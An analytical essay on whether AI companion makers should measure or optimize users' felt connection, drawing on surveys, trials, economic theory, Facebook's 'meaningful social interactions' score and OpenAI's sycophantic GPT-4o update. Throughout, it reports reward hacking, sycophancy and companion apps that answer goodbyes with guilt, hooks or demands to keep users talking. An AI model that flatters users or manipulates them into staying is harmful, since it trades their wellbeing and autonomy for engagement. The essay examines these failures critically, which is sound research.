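Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who interacted more intensively at the start later used the chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves, after controlling for where they started on both measures. A difference of one standard deviation in intensity was associated with a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in each. People who initially named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots also interacted more intensively later, but how much people disclosed at the start did not predict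 later intensity. A score based on what people confide may therefore be less tied to use than one based on companionship.

"Use" can mean how often people open an app or how long they stay. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people who reported a better working relationship with a chatbot used it more often, but not for longer at a time. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar split for Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, where the users with the longest sessions had fewer of them and those with the most sessions had shorter ones. A company that switched its target from session length to connection might truthfully report shorter conversations while people opened the app more often.

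A correlation doesn't establish that raising closeness will raise use. Closeness may lead people to use the product more, or frequent use may make them feel close. Loneliness may also cause both, in which case raising one might not change the other. Zhang and colleagues did not assign anyone to use Character.AI more or less, so their data can't show which explanation is right. Even without knowing, a team that tries many changes and keeps those that raise reported closeness will keep any that do so by increasing contact, such as notifications, which are usually easier to build than better conversations.

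### Leaving out the people who leave

If ten users have connection scores of 1 through 10, their average is 5.5. If the three with the lowest scores stop using the product, the average rises to 7, though nobody feels any closer.

This could easily happen at a real company. Of the 439 people in the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. People who had used it more intensively were more likely to have stayed. Their odds of staying were nearly twice as high for each additional unit of intensity (odds ratio 1.95). Using it for companionship and disclosing more made no clear difference. On this evidence, a score that includes frequency would rise as light users left, while one based only on disclosure might not.

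Among the 331 people who kept using the chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217 over the year. A company that surveyed only its current users could publish that increase as evidence of deepening relationships. The claim would be accurate for those users, but it would leave out the 108 people who quit, some of whom may have found the product useless or met a partner.

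ElliQ's survey came after 30 days to give companionship time to develop, as Broadbent and colleagues explain. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what living with the robot is like. But anyone who gives up on it in the second week is never surveyed, and their absence improves the results. The remedy is to base the results on everyone who started and to contact those who left, which costs more than a survey on the robot's own screen.

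### Training on the score

The three routes described so far require a person to look at a number and make a decision, but training can remove that step. Developers can check an AI's answer to a math problem, but *Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on training an AI companion, notes that companionship has no such ground truth. Developers therefore often train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly on a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like a reply. The paper warns that such models invite "reward hacking", in which the chatbot learns to raise the score in ways users don't really want.

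The change in a user's loneliness over a year would be a better signal than a liked reply, but it arrives too late and too rarely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem. If someone feels better in March, it is hard to tell which of several thousand replies since January helped. Training needs frequent feedback, so developers substitute something they can observe at every turn.

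Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with characters, openly optimized for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on signals such as whether the user wrote back after each reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies and the system sent the one with the highest score, so the developers didn't have to retrain the chatbot itself. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. The developers could have trained for connection with much the same method by labeling replies according to whether the user then disclosed something personal.

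Meta has tried training its chatbot, Meta AI, on a signal closer to affection, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) considered thumbs up, thumbs down and hearts as signals of user satisfaction. They chose the heart as a training signal partly because it had the strongest positive link with retention. When the share of replies that a new user gave a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

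The team trained a reward model on a million examples and gave it either a small or a larger weight alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the larger weight increased hearts by 28%, with the biggest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users had been giving hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so the increase reflects the reactions of a small minority. The chatbot also became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

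The chatbot learned to say goodbye rather than keep people talking, because users often give a heart at the end of a chat. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

This counts against the idea that training on warmth must produce a clingy companion. Under enough pressure, a target that correlates with retention can produce behavior that seems likely to reduce retention. What the model learns depends on when and why people give the signal, and hearts happen to cluster at farewells. A score that includes frequency, or the number of turns on a personal topic, would not favor endings in this way. Han and colleagues list retention, engagement and trust as long-term measures they would like to optimize next.

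Outsiders will have trouble finding out which companies do this because, as Chu and colleagues point out, companies rarely disclose what they reward in training. Their method uses conversations to infer the reward that would best explain a chatbot's replies, but they note that it can't recover the reward its developers actually used.

### Rewarding the part that can be measured

Economists worked out much of this problem for employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer, the principal, who can measure only some of the tasks of a worker, the agent. In their main example, a school that pays teachers by test results may get better results, but it may also get less curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

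Their first proposition concerns a building contractor who divides effort between something vital but unmeasurable, such as attention to detail, and something measurable, such as finishing on time. The contractor finds an hour of either task equally burdensome, and will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. The customer values finishing on time, but a punctual job with no attention to detail is worth nothing.

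Under a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the hours as the customer asks. If the customer adds even a small bonus for punctuality, only the hours spent on finishing early earn extra money, so the contractor spends every hour on that rather than on detail, and the customer gets a worthless job. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though punctuality is valuable and even if the customer can measure it perfectly.

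For a companion, the measurable task is raising C and the vital one is improving the user's life. The proposition is extreme because it assumes that the tasks compete for every hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, in which the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂·(k₁₂/k₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. In the fraction, the numerator k₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes the other harder and negative if it makes the other easier. The denominator k₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. The reward should shrink, possibly to nothing, if the tasks compete, and grow if they help each other.

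The disagreement about connection scores is largely about the sign of k₁₂. A team that improves the robot's memory of what people tell it probably makes it both better liked and more useful, so rewarding that team for connection would do good. If the team adds notifications instead, it spends its time only on raising the score. A company that rewards a higher score would reward the team in both cases, and it can't tell them apart without measuring something else.

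The theory also relies on people doing some unmeasured work because they like it or think it right. Product teams presumably do, but a training algorithm doesn't, so developers have to supply other rewards or limits. Meta's team gave helpfulness and safety their own rewards and penalized the model for drifting too far from its starting point. With the larger weight on hearts, helpfulness fell by 16% and the team saw repetitive goodbyes. With the smaller weight, helpfulness fell by 4% and they didn't see the repetition. This fits the economics, which suggests that weak incentives on a partial measure do less damage than strong ones.

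### What people do and what they want

The multitask model explains why a team might neglect users, but a team that cares only about its users can also go wrong if it infers what they want from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a team to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

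They model a person as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and wants the next item whenever it looks appealing. System 2 is reflective, and the researchers treat its preferences as the person's real ones. The person consumes items one at a time. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 still has an interest in more, and a probability p that system 1 carries on regardless. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v on average. Time spent on the platform also has a cost W, which is whatever the person would have got from doing something else. The net benefit S and the length of the session T are then, on average,

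S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the person wants. The second covers the part after they would have liked to stop, which makes the session longer and the person worse off.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. With no pull from system 1, the session lasts five items and the net benefit is 5. If the platform makes its content harder to put down, so that p rises to 0.5, the session grows to six items and the net benefit falls to 4. At p = 0.8, the session lasts nine items and the net benefit is 1. At p = 5/6, it lasts ten items and the net benefit is 0. Beyond that point the person would be better off never visiting, so they stop visiting, based on system 2's judgment, and the session length drops from ten items to zero. The longest session therefore leaves the user with no net benefit, a result Kleinberg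 and colleagues prove in general for changes of this sort.

Now suppose the platform improves its content instead, raising q to 0.9 and leaving p at zero. The session again lasts ten items, but the net benefit is 10. Someone who sees only session lengths can't tell these two platforms apart.

This bears on the XiaoIce defense. Measuring over months penalizes a product that makes people so much worse off that they leave. But in this model, people leave only once the benefit falls below zero, so a company that maximizes long-run use may reduce that benefit to zero without losing them.

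The model describes feeds of posts and videos and assumes that each item is independent of the last, which isn't true of conversation. A companion may also change W, which the model holds fixed. If someone lets their friendships lapse, the alternative to another hour with the chatbot gets worse. In the example with p = 5/6, halving W raises the product's net benefit from 0 to 5, even though the chatbot hasn't improved and the person has lost something better to do. A survey asking how much people would miss the chatbot would count this as a gain.

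Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that use is a bad sign. Some content is more like salad than chips, and it is fine for people to keep going back for more. They also show a mixed case, in which making content more tempting also makes it more valuable. Use and benefit then rise together up to a point, after which more use no longer means more benefit.

### The case for measuring the bond

A companion can't help people who don't use it, and a maker that ignored use would miss the most common way such products fail. Heavy use can also be a sensible response to a lack of alternatives. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already relied on general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most used them to fill gaps, such as when a therapist wasn't available or a worry was too small to take to a friend. They valued getting immediate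 answers and not being judged, though they also reported dependency. Labeling them overusers would ignore what alternatives they had.

Supporters of connection metrics can go further and argue that the bond may be how the product helps, rather than a side effect. Psychotherapy offers a precedent in the working alliance, the cooperative relationship between therapist and client. *Psychotherapy Works* cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies, covering more than 30,000 courses of therapy, in which a better alliance predicted a better outcome with a correlation of 0.278. Therapists who are generally better at forming alliances also get somewhat better results. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* adds that, early in therapy, a patient's symptoms tended to be lower when that patient rated the alliance higher, and each seemed to influence the other. This within-patient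 pattern makes it harder to argue that likeable patients get better anyway.

The effect also appears outside in-person therapy. *Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based digital therapy, found that a stronger alliance predicted better results for six of the seven interventions in which researchers had tested this. *A bridge, not a destination* reports that chatbots sometimes get alliance scores comparable to those of human therapists. Users may be projecting some of that bond, but if it helps someone get out of bed, it isn't obvious why the projection should count against it.

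So a maker has good reasons to want users to trust the product and feel understood by it. The analogy supports measuring the bond, but it gives much less support to the kind of score a company is likely to build.

First, an alliance includes agreement on the goals of therapy and the tasks for reaching them, as well as a bond. A client can adore a therapist and still have a poor alliance because they never agreed on what the sessions were for. Someone who chats with a companion every night often hasn't agreed on any goal with it. ElliQ comes closer to an alliance than most chatbots because it negotiates health goals with its users, but frequency and consistency of use don't show whether those negotiations went well.

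Therapists also have duties that can conflict with being liked. Vecchione and colleagues list clinical judgment, accountability and the capacity to challenge patterns that keep a person in distress. Chatbots may challenge users less as a relationship goes on. Chu and colleagues analyzed transcripts from a 2025 study by Hwang and colleagues, in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. The chatbot asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as time passed. It also became more likely to set boundaries or refer them elsewhere than to push back. A referral may be good advice, but it doesn't replace the patient questioning a therapist would offer.

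A correlation of 0.278 also means that the alliance accounts for only about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Of two clients chosen at random, the one with the better alliance would have the better outcome about 59% of the time, assuming that both measures follow the usual bell curve. This is a useful finding about therapy, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular product works. *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* acknowledges that the alliance's causal role remains controversial even among specialists.

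More important, researchers found this figure by measuring the alliance and symptoms separately and comparing the two. A companion maker could do the same with its connection score. Until it does, it hasn't shown that the score is related to symptoms the way the alliance is. If clinics paid therapists by their alliance scores, some would become better therapists, but others would stop saying things that clients don't want to hear, and the correlation that justified the bonus would probably weaken.

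### Monitoring a score and optimizing it

A company monitors its connection score if it investigates why the score rose or fell, but it optimizes the score if it uses those changes to decide what to build.

Meta's hearts worked well for monitoring. Before training on them, Han and colleagues used their reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been tuned to win hearts. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with the rates of hearts in live tests. The team suggested using the model to decide which versions to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Once they trained the chatbot on it, hearts still went up as predicted, but they no longer reliably indicated a good reply, because the chatbot had learned a way to get hearts without replying well.

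A better measure doesn't remove the distinction. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose judging AI systems by their effect on people's health, relationships, finances and other parts of life. They say their measure isn't ready to serve as an AI's reward function, and they want trials and independent validation before anyone relies on it where the stakes are high. They also want safeguards so that a gain in one part of life can't hide a serious loss in another. The invented score C has no such safeguard, so enough frequency can make up for any loss of depth.

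Monitoring can turn into optimizing without anybody announcing it. Suppose the robot's maker never trains on C and pays no bonuses for it, but has a rule against releasing any change that lowers it. The rule sounds like a safety check, but it would block the club, at −0.14, and allow the extra prompts. After a dozen releases, the robot would have moved in much the same direction as if the company had set out to maximize C, though more slowly.

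A company that wanted the score only for monitoring would have to be willing to ship the club and accept the lower score. The score would still be very useful. If an 84-year-old who normally talks to her robot every morning stops for a week, she may be in hospital, the microphone may have broken, or she may have made a friend, and someone can phone to ask.

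## What happened when other products optimized for connection or approval?

The robot maker whose score blocks a useful change is hypothetical, but Facebook ran its main product on a score of that kind, and OpenAI once released a ChatGPT update largely because users liked it. We can follow both decisions from the inside through leaked documents and the companies' own statements. For companion apps, the evidence comes from outside researchers, who have recorded how the apps respond when people say goodbye but don't know which metrics the makers were trying to raise.

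### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", as Mark Zuckerberg put it in a post quoted by Fortune (2018). The News Feed, the personalized stream of posts where people spent most of their time on the site, would favor posts from friends and family over those from publishers, as well as posts likely to start a conversation. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri, the head of the feed, gave the example of a friend seeking advice. He added that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting.

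To run the feed this way, Facebook needed a connection score. Drawing on internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed, Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how staff produced one in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual to predict how many more posts people would then write. So from the start, the points for a comment depended partly on what comments meant to people and partly on engagement, in the form of how much comments got people to post.

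Facebook's original formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare with no text added, and 30 for a "significant" comment, one of about five words or more. Facebook could then multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. The formula ignored whether a comment was kind, so a stranger's comment of "you should be ashamed of yourself" would earn 9 points, as much as likes from nine close friends, assuming that close friends count in full.

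Facebook's researchers noticed problems within a year of the change. One found in November 2018 that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that BuzzFeed's chief executive had complained that fall about pressure on his staff to make bad content. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. The change also had benefits, since users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

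Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a political party has a motive to blame an algorithm for its own attacks on opponents. The finding about clicks is a correlation, so it can't show what the feed would have been like under the old ranking. The researchers' memos on reshares are harder to dismiss, because they report that misinformation and toxicity were unusually common in the kind of post the score rewarded. None of these findings concerns whether friends became closer, which was the purpose of the change.

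### Less time, more daily users

Three weeks after Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook, the company reported a fall of roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each daily user (Facebook, 2018). But this drop of about 5% came in the last three months of 2017, before the new ranking (BBC, *Facebook users spending less time online*). Facebook attributed the drop to earlier changes, such as showing fewer viral videos. Nieman Lab's *Is Facebook celebrating time better spent, or time spent elsewhere?* (2018) raised the possibility that users were already drifting away, since the number of daily users in North America had just fallen for the first time.

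The company tested the effects of the new ranking in August 2018. According to Hagey and Horwitz, time spent declined, but comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly rose. According to an internal note from November 2019 that Metz cites, the change led to more daily users, more revenue and even more time looking at the feed during 2018. The two accounts seem to conflict on time, unless the first covers all of Facebook and the second only the feed, but they agree on daily users, the number that mattered most to the business. A company can gain on engagement even when time spent falls, which is relevant to OpenAI because it rejects time spent as a goal but monitors return visits.

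Facebook also judged its connection score by its effect on how much people used the product. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for the score "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better strategy. When the score turned out to be hurting daily use on Android phones in India, staff proposed relying on it less and recommending more video. Both reasons for moving away from the score concerned usage, which is odd for a measure of friendship. They are consistent with testimony by the technology critic Tristan Harris, cited in a senator's written questions to Meta (2021), that Facebook judged its teams on sessions and weekly users rather than on time.

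Protecting the score, known inside Facebook as MSI, could also prevent fixes. Part of the algorithm boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on as the posts passed down a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that doing so helped limit false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed going further. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The same rule stopped the invented robot maker from helping its users join a club.

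Meta disputes this account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of inventing motives for Facebook's staff. A spokeswoman told Metz that the score was no "sea change", because Facebook already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* partly supports her, reporting that emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017. Facebook also kept revising the formula. In 2020 it decided to cut the angry emoji to zero points, after staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend.

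In a defense reprinted in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* and reported by Wagner (2021), Zuckerberg said Facebook made the change knowing that people would spend less time on the site, and asked whether a company that put profit ahead of people would do that. This is a fair point, especially since he had publicly predicted the drop. But internal documents show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Even a company that cared only about profit would have had reason to accept less time on the site in order to keep its users.

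Much of the damage on Facebook depended on publishers and political parties that competed for space in a feed and learned what the score rewarded. An older person's robot has no feed or publishers, so this problem is less likely to recur there, unless a model trained on the score learns what it rewards, as the publishers did. Facebook's management behavior is much more relevant, because any company can judge its connection score by whether it increases use, or reject an improvement that would reduce use.

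Facebook's measure was better in one respect, because it counted contact between people, at least in principle, while the signs of "trust" that Broadbent and colleagues list for ElliQ count contact with the robot. A score like Facebook's would go up if a robot got a woman to message her sister every day.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case is closer to companion AI because it involved a chatbot, with no feed and, at the time, no advertising. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI regularly adjusted it by training it on several reward signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal. That signal had been limiting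 sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers then narrowed many candidates for release down to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety, and tested these on some users. Users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and excessive in its praise. OpenAI released HH on April 25. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

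Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledges behavior worse than flattery, including validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began returning everyone to an earlier version the next day.

The two accounts of the decision differ in emphasis. OpenAI writes that the people who tried the model liked it, and lists "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure, but doesn't mention return visits. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily from then on.

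That diagnosis is only partly convincing. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, while next-day return reflects the whole experience, and HH did well on both. Perhaps three-month retention would have exposed its sycophancy. But the March version that OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a series of updates that year increased use.

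The same reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and a collection of cases can't establish how often ChatGPT made people worse. The cases still show why a chatbot's tendency to agree with users can be dangerous as well as embarrassing.

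OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over a model's behavior even when user tests look good. Later that year it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users felt they had lost a friend. By October Altman was ready to accommodate them, and customers could choose a friendlier personality. This may be harmless, but it shows that there was still demand for the warmer model after the rollback.

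A maker of companions for older people could repeat the training mistake even if it sold no ads. If a woman tells her robot that taking her new tablets isn't worth the trouble, she may well prefer a version that agrees with her. Return visits would be even less informative than they were for ChatGPT. Because ElliQ starts most of its interactions itself, nearly every owner might count as a daily user, including those who are tired of it.

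This kind of problem would probably also take longer to detect in a companion robot. OpenAI's most vocal users compared their experiences in public, and the company reversed the change within a weekend. Someone who lives alone with a robot may have nobody to show when it starts praising everything she says. Her doctor's one-page summary of her activity would, if anything, look better than before.

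### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

People often tell a chatbot that they are leaving, whereas they would simply close a website, and an app can use the farewell to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 11% and 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

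To see how often this happens, the researchers tested six popular apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them classified the app's reply. Five of the apps responded manipulatively to 374 of 1,000 farewells (37%). The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, responded manipulatively to none of its 200.

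Of the 374 replies, 128 suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 79 implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and 74 pressed the user for an answer. Another 58 tempted the user with a reason to stay, 50 described holding the user back, and 12 ignored the goodbye. Some replies were counted in more than one category. Some categories are much more serious than others. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", particularly after only four exchanges. On several of the apps, the testers were also talking to role-play characters, whose behavior may be part of the fiction.

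The ranking of the apps doesn't fit any simple theory about motives. Chai, whose developers openly trained for engagement in 2023 and which shows ads, tried to keep users from leaving least often of the five. Replika did so more than twice as often, though its founder has said that the app tries to nudge users towards real people. The audit is evidence of how Replika behaves, and it fits badly with that statement, but it doesn't reveal what the company optimizes. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or some side effect of fine-tuning, and their paper includes no response from the companies. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time, shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them.

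The researchers then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion named Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply differed slightly from the one in the first experiment.

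| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The effects were modest in absolute terms, since even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half. That reply also had an advantage, because it promised one more thing and people had to write back to hear it.

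Curiosity explained much of the extra engagement when Jessie had something more to say, but enjoyment explained none of it. Anger explained some of the extra messages, many of which were complaints. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook made them more curious but didn't change their enjoyment, whether they had chatted for five minutes beforehand or fifteen. Of 250 conversations in which people wrote back, about three-quarters contained another attempt to leave, and 43% contained polite replies, such as "You take care of yourself too."

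A connection score could easily count such messages as a success, because they are extra interactions and comforting a companion looks like closeness. A company that also tracked retention would probably drop the arm-grabbing, which made people want to quit, but it would have no reason to drop the hook, which held people longest and didn't put anyone off. However, the ratings of intent to quit come from people reading about an imaginary app, so real users might tire of the hook after hearing it every night.

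The participants were in their forties on average, and the researchers didn't report results for older people separately. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests a companion that seems hurt by a goodbye appeals to people's urge to look after others. Older users who have lost relatives or pets might be especially susceptible because they have fewer others to care for. This is plausible but untested, and the experiments give it little support. Of the five replies, the needy one held people for the shortest time, and guilt explained none of the effects. But the participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, so the results may not apply to a widow who has had a robot on her table for months.

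The farewell applies well to companion apps on an older person's phone but less well to a robot, because a robot stays in the room and a conversation with it may trail off until the robot starts the next one. The nearest equivalent to a farewell is how the robot reacts when someone turns down a suggestion, asks for quiet or mentions that they are going out. Its maker could also use the hook to open a conversation, by having the robot announce that it has something to tell the user. Researchers could adapt the audit by declining 200 of a robot's suggestions and recording how soon it tries again and whether it sounds hurt.

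## Does a closer bond with a chatbot go with better wellbeing?

Facebook and OpenAI both got into trouble by relying too heavily on a measure of connection or approval. Even a more cautious company would be using a poor measure if people who feel close to a chatbot are no better off than people who don't. Researchers have studied this link between closeness and wellbeing mainly in students and in adults recruited online, over periods from a few minutes to about a year.

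Reverse causation makes the results hard to interpret, because lonely people have more reason to use a companion chatbot. Suppose people who take up a chatbot start with a score of 50 on the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale, everyone else scores 44, and the chatbot lowers each user's score by 3. A survey would then find users 3 points lonelier than non-users, even though the chatbot had helped every one of them.

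A trial avoids this by assigning people at random, so the groups start out about equally lonely. A study that follows the same people over time can compare those who started out equally lonely, but a divorce or a new job could still affect both their loneliness and their chatbot use. A single survey can't establish whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, and researchers can adjust only for differences they thought to measure.

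People usually rate their bond with a chatbot after using it for a while, so they may feel close to it because it helped them. Closeness would then go with benefit even if it didn't cause it, and a company that made people feel closer by other means, such as having the chatbot say it had missed them, might not help them at all.

### Relief after a chat, loneliness after two weeks

The most favorable results cover the shortest periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and three colleagues report experiments that measured loneliness just after a chat. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper among those suggesting that companions can reduce loneliness and help users feel heard. Three of its four authors also wrote the audit of manipulative farewells, so they are willing to criticize these products.

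*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) cites two more studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. It also cites a report that some Replika users credited their chatbot with stopping suicidal thoughts. Such a benefit could matter enormously to a few people without noticeably changing a large group's average score.

Relief after a conversation is valuable, particularly to someone having a bad evening with nobody to call. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested whether that relief accumulates over repeated conversations. They assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student. Others texted Sam, a chatbot designed to give consistent support based on principles from relationship science. The rest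 wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

Only the students who texted a peer were less lonely at the end of the trial, according to UBC's account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam, the chatbot, did no better than the journal. The lead author said the team had thought the chatbot might help as much as the fellow student.

Because the researchers assigned the tasks at random, reverse causation can't explain the result. But the setting favored the human, since first-year students can meet a classmate in person and may stay friends through their final year, while a housebound 84-year-old has fewer such chances. The students didn't choose Sam, and people who seek out a companion may get more from it. The trial also didn't vary how close anyone felt to the chatbot. It shows that two weeks of daily support from one chatbot didn't reduce loneliness in this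 group, though each chat may still have been pleasant.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a larger trial for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, a daily impersonal prompt, or no set topic). The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

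The personal prompts and the expressive voice come closest in this research to testing deeper connection. If confiding in a chatbot or hearing warmth in its voice made people less lonely, those groups should have ended the month less lonely than the others. In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. In the first version, from March 2025, they had reported several small effects, including slightly less loneliness with voice than with text, but the revision supersedes those results.

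The trial did find that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. In the first version's analysis, people who spent more time with it each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with less human contact than others who had started at the same level. The link was strongest for dependence and weak for loneliness. People's loneliness at the start predicted their loneliness at the end far better than their time with the chatbot did.

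The trial didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT each day, so this pattern is a correlation even though it comes from a randomized trial. Someone whose month was going badly might have both talked to ChatGPT more and ended up lonelier. As a rough check, we can compare the groups assigned to the expressive voice and to text. The expressive-voice group used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% more than the text group's 4.4. If more use made people lonelier, the expressive-voice group should have ended up lonelier, but the revised analysis found no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that the extra use was harmless, because two more minutes a day may be too few to matter, and the voice may have had benefits that offset any harm.

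Participants in the trial averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, barely above the required five, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Character.AI users in the study by Zhang and colleagues typically reported about half an hour a day. The trial therefore can't show the effects of spending an hour with a companion every evening.

Across all participants, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible explanations.

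At the end of the month, participants rated how they saw the chatbot, much as a company might survey its users. Those who trusted it more or saw it as a friend would have scored high on a connection survey, but they were more emotionally dependent on it and had more problematic use. Those who saw it as a friend also had less contact with people.

Other kinds of connection were associated with better outcomes. People who thought ChatGPT recognized their negative feelings and cared about them had more human contact, and those who felt moved by its apparent emotions were less lonely. These associations were all weak, and some may be due to chance because they came from many exploratory comparisons. In the same analyses, older participants ended up slightly more dependent, though probably few were very old.

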